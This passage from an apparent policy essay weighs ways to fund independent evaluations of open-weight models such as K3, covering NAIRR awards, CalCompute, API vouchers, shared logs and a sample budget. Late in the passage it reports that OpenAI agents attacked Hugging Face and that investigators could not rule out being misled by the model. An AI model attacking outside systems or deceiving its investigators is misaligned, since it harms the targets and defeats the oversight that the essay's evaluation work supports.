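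The wait is a bigger problem. Applicants for a research award submit a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers read in a roughly monthly cycle. Applicants hear the result within three months, and getting access to the machine takes another one to three weeks. An evaluator who applied on 27 July 2026, when K3's weights came out, could have waited until 27 October for a decision and mid-November for access. The promised wait has also grown. In May 2024 the University of Rhode Island told applicants to expect a decision by the end of the month they applied, and NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* later said the end of the following month.

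A newer start-up award is much faster. It covers up to three months on one machine, and reviewers answer within two weeks. If access then takes as long as it does for a research award, an evaluator could have started on K3 between 17 and 31 August. The award is meant for trying out a machine and preparing a larger request, but its stated uses include benchmarking, so a short evaluation might fit.

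Applying before the release would be better still, but the instructions tell applicants to wait until they are ready to use the resources immediately. An evaluator could perhaps propose a year's work on open-weight models in general, start with one already released, and switch when a more important one appears. NAIRR could make this easier by approving evaluators in advance and letting them choose the model later.

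#### Open results and company reviewers

NAIRR requires recipients to make their research products openly available. This is sensible for most science but could cause trouble for dangerous-capability tests. An evaluator who trains K3 to help with cyberattacks in order to measure the worst case should not publish the resulting weights, or a private test set that could end up in a later model's training data. Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to declare restrictions such as export-controlled code or private data, so reviewers may accept an exception. Evaluators would need to get one in writing before they start.

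The committee that matches projects to resources has a representative from every provider, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer could therefore learn about a test of its own model before the test begins. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can request that their proposals stay hidden from the other partners. An independent evaluator may benefit more from this confidentiality than from the extra credits a company could provide.

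### California's plan for a public cloud

CalCompute is the only government scheme covered here with official backing specifically for independent testing, and it doesn't exist yet. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, called for a plan for this public computing service. The law's text on Counsel Stack describes a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with staff to run it and train users, and a California State Assembly analysis gives its purpose as "AI research and safety testing". California Compute, which campaigns for the service, notes that it can't begin until the legislature funds it.

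The legislature has not funded CalCompute. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that the project was missing from the state budget after a review in May. An independent group that had been working with the state's Government Operations Agency then organised the planning consortium itself, with the agency's approval. An appeal on the funding site Manifund sought donations to write the report that the law requires. The consortium expects to deliver it by 1 January 2027.

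On 16 November the agency published its own AI safety recommendations, which include using CalCompute to give independent researchers enough computing power to test advanced systems, check safety measures and look for security risks. Daniel Romo, who directs the consortium, supports this but calls safety oversight "such a small aspect" of what CalCompute is for. Evaluators would probably share the service with universities, charities and community groups, and might have to wait behind them for access in the weeks after a model is released.

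### Britain, Europe, Canada and the charities

Britain's AI Research Resource has more than enough hardware to evaluate open-weight models. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, so a model that needed 32 chips would use less than 1% of them. California Compute puts the cost of the British programme at £300 million and the cost of its EU equivalent at €7 billion.

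The EU runs its scheme through EuroHPC, a partnership that buys supercomputers for European countries. According to *California Compute*, the scheme has 15 AI Factories, centres that combine these machines with support for their users. When the factories opened to industry in 2025, start-ups and small companies could get free GPU time, and small projects could begin within days. A small European auditing company may therefore have a better chance of getting computing time there than through most company credit programmes, which favour universities.

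Canada's AI Compute Access Fund, worth up to C$300 million, also favoured small and medium-sized companies when it took applications in 2025. It repaid part of what they spent on computing to develop AI products. This suits evaluators poorly because they have no product and would still have to find the rest of the money.

Charities and safety institutes are more likely to fund safety work explicitly. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, built a cluster that was free for approved safety researchers. In 2023 it had 256 A100s with 80 GB of memory each, and K3's weights alone would fill 20 of them. AISI's Alignment Project, launched in 2025, offered grants of up to £1 million along with cloud computing. But it was a competition for research proposals on how to keep advanced AI under control, and grant competitions are a slow way to fund tests of a newly released model.

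### Grants of GPU time or vouchers for APIs?

NAIRR, the CREATE AI Act and CalCompute all centre on access to machines. Machine access is the only form of subsidy that covers work on a model's activations or training harmful versions of the model. The strongest objection is that it wastes money on all other work, since generating K3's output cost about nine times as much on 16 rented H200s as through Moonshot's API.

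Vouchers for APIs would suit most tests of behaviour. NAIRR already provides some tokens and credits, and Groq, one of its partners, hosts gpt-oss-120b. Evaluators avoid set-up and can start within minutes. But they are also subject to the host's filter, hidden settings and usage rules, and the public pays for a score that may not reflect how the published weights behave. A voucher from a single company is much the same as that company's own credits, but a voucher that works with any host would reduce this problem because evaluators could repeat part of a test elsewhere.

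A sensible programme would offer both, with vouchers as the default and GPU time for applicants who can explain why they need the weights.

### A public endpoint for open-weight models

A public body could also run each major open-weight model itself and let approved evaluators use it. It would load the published weights with the developer's recommended software, return token probabilities, apply no filter and announce every change. Evaluators would get most of the convenience of an API and would know how the model was being run.

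Parts of this idea already have support. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* recommends free, publicly supported services, and the National Deep Inference Fabric runs one for research on models' internals. CalCompute could host such an endpoint if it is ever built, although the law doesn't require one.

Renting 16 H200s for a year at the September price would cost about $640,000. The machines could host a new release every month, but they could serve only a few people at a time. With K3 loaded, three busy agents would use all their capacity. An endpoint of this size could check other hosts and answer short questions, but it couldn't replace those hosts.

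The strongest objection is that one mistake by the operator would affect every study. If it used the wrong chat template, dozens of studies would report consistent but wrong scores. With several hosts that have different faults, the scores would at least differ, giving evaluators a reason to look for a problem. The operator would therefore have to publish its full configuration and reproduce the developer's scores before giving anyone access. It would also need to vet its users, because an unfiltered K3 is useful to attackers who can't afford to run it themselves.

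A cheaper version would need the GPUs for only about a day per model. The operator would publish the model's answers to a large set of standard prompts, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin did for five models, and then shut down the machines.

### Making developers pay

California's Government Operations Agency proposes to fund CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations. The proposal differs from the common fund proposed in Tech Policy Press because the state would collect the money, and developers could not withdraw it after a bad result.

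However, a surcharge would raise nothing until these organisations start charging fees. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that SB 813, which the legislature passed in August, gives the state until 1 January 2028 to certify them. The amounts may also be small. A 5% surcharge would need $14.4 million in fees to raise $720,000 a year.

The more basic objection is that the surcharge, like the common fund, could make closed developers pay for tests of their open-weight rivals. A Chinese developer that never hires a Californian verifier would contribute nothing. A levy on AI services sold in California, including hosted open-weight models, would spread the cost more fairly, but it would be harder to collect and would raise prices at the hosts that small evaluators depend on.

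### Paying once and sharing the logs

Different evaluators often pay for the same run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes an AI company, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist who each test overlapping models on overlapping benchmarks, then publish little more than a final score. If all four ran PaperBench at $9,500 per run, they would spend $38,000. If they shared their logs, each would have four repeats to compare for the same total spending, and would know far more about how much the score varies.

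The EvalEval Coalition proposes its Every Eval Ever format for this purpose. The format comes with a program that validates files and converters for logs from HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect, so an evaluator who already uses one of those harnesses can contribute without much extra work.

The EvalEval survey argues that reusing each expensive run once would save more than all methods of shortening benchmarks combined. That is plausible for tests in which the agent trains models, but less convincing for other agent tests, where Ndzomga's filter already helps. Sharing runs also avoids leaving out any part of the test.

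NAS-Bench-101, a table of results for thousands of small neural network designs, is a good precedent. Building it took more than 100 years of processor time on Google's TPU chips. Researchers comparing methods of finding good designs could then look up results instead of running computations that could take 100 GPU-hours or more per comparison. The table stayed useful because it covered a fixed set of designs, whereas a table of results for AI models needs new entries every month, and someone has to keep paying for them.

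The strongest objection to pooling is that it reduces the number of independent checks. A second group that repeats a sample with the same code will catch random faults but not a leaked test question, because the leak is in the code. Part of the pooled money should therefore go to a group that writes its own set-up and reads the logs.

Public logs also make it easier for developers to train their models on the test, and logs from cyber evaluations may contain working exploits. Access to logs of dangerous tests would need to be restricted, and only the scores and settings made public.

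### An illustrative budget for twelve releases

The calculation below is illustrative, not a published estimate. It assumes that a funder wants one thorough outside evaluation of each important open-weight release, and that there is about one such release a month.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPU rental | 16 H200s × 336 hours × $4.56 | $24,500 |
| Agent tests | 8 repeats × ($40,000 ÷ 9 models) | $35,500 |
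| One release | | $60,000 |
| Twelve releases | | $720,000 |

The rental covers two weeks of work that needs the weights, such as training probes and checking hosts against a trusted copy. The agent tests run through an API because 16 H200s would be too slow for them. The cost of those tests is HAL's total spending divided by the number of models it covered.

That average is probably too high for most open-weight models, because HAL tried several models with more than one set-up and spent much of its money on expensive closed models. If each repeat cost $800, the median that Ndzomga calculated for one agent, eight repeats would cost $6,400 and the total for a release would be about $31,000. But if the GPU supplier rented only by the month, the rental would rise to $52,500 and the annual total to about $1.06 million.

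The budget also omits:

- staff, who would probably cost more than any other missing item
- judge models, simulated users and people to check the grades
- failed attempts to load the model, and GPUs left idle overnight
- new private tests, for which a single unpublished software vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000
- training harmful versions, which for 45 versions of K3 could cost $375,000 before anyone tests them
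- long simulated cyberattacks, at $30 to $300 per attempt with K3
- runs of closed models for comparison

Adding two full-time evaluators, at an assumed $200,000 each including overheads, would bring the total to $1.12 million. The real figure would be higher, because two people could hardly set up, test and write up a large new model every month.

Even so, $720,000 is only about a tenth of what the NAIRR operations centre receives each year, and not much more than the $600,000 that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI for computing. A national government could easily afford it but a university department could not, so who pays matters more than the exact total.

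### Is money really the tightest limit?

Some critics would spend the money on people instead. Their best evidence comes from METR's investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI donated. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. The work took six days instead of the planned two, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge complained of "completely inadequate human time".

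More credits would not have solved that problem, because extra computing is of limited use if nobody has time to check what it produces. At the salary assumed above, $400,000 would pay two people to investigate for a year. The investigators also couldn't rule out that the model had misled them, since a version of it had taken part in the attack.

But investigating one company's agents is different from routinely testing a new model. Kapoor and colleagues had the staff and software for HAL, and still ran most combinations only once because of the cost. Nobody seems to have asked a broad sample of evaluators what they would do with another $50,000. Asking them would be a cheap way to find out how many are also limited by money.

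Even if access is the main obstacle for evaluators, as some argue, a subsidy can achieve more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Once a model's weights are released, access depends largely on paying for GPUs or finding a willing host.

### Political influence

Public funding can make evaluators dependent on politicians. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes how officials at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The story concerns a government institute, but an administration that wants early word of the institute's test results may also take an interest in researchers with public grants.

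California has a different conflict of interest. In June, the governor announced a contract that gives state agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price, according to StateScoop. The state would therefore own CalCompute while being a customer of one of the companies whose models CalCompute's users might test.

A more ordinary risk is loss of funding. NAIRR came close to its expiry date, and CalCompute was dropped from a budget before it had bought any GPUs. Evaluators who rely on one scheme could lose their computing for reasons unrelated to their findings.

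A government that cancels an award can stop the work on its own machines, but because the weights are open, the evaluator keeps the model files and can continue elsewhere if another funder steps in. Governments would also find it harder to punish an unwelcome result if awards lasted several years and outside experts chose the recipients. The same precautions would help against pressure from companies. Evaluators with both public and charitable money are safer than those with only one.

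### Paying for wasteful tests

Free computing may also encourage people to run expensive tests that yield little information. The EvalEval survey points out that leaderboards showing only accuracy reward researchers for spending more. On Online Mind2Web, one agent using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% for $1,577, while another using GPT-5 scored 42% for $171. In most of HAL's comparisons, a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy.

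NAIRR's application rules are a reasonable defence against waste. Applicants have to show how they calculated the computing they need, preferably from a small trial on the same kind of machine, and reviewers can reduce the amount. A funder of evaluations could also require teams to publish the cost beside every score, and could release the money in stages so that a team with a broken scaffold finds out after spending $500 rather than $35,000.

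Funders shouldn't take this too far, because a cheap test isn't always the efficient one. In AISI's cyber tests, some abilities appeared only after tens of millions of tokens, so an application reviewer who insisted on a lower limit would have saved money but missed them. An expensive run in which the model fails at the task can also be worth funding if the purpose was to find out whether the model could do something dangerous.
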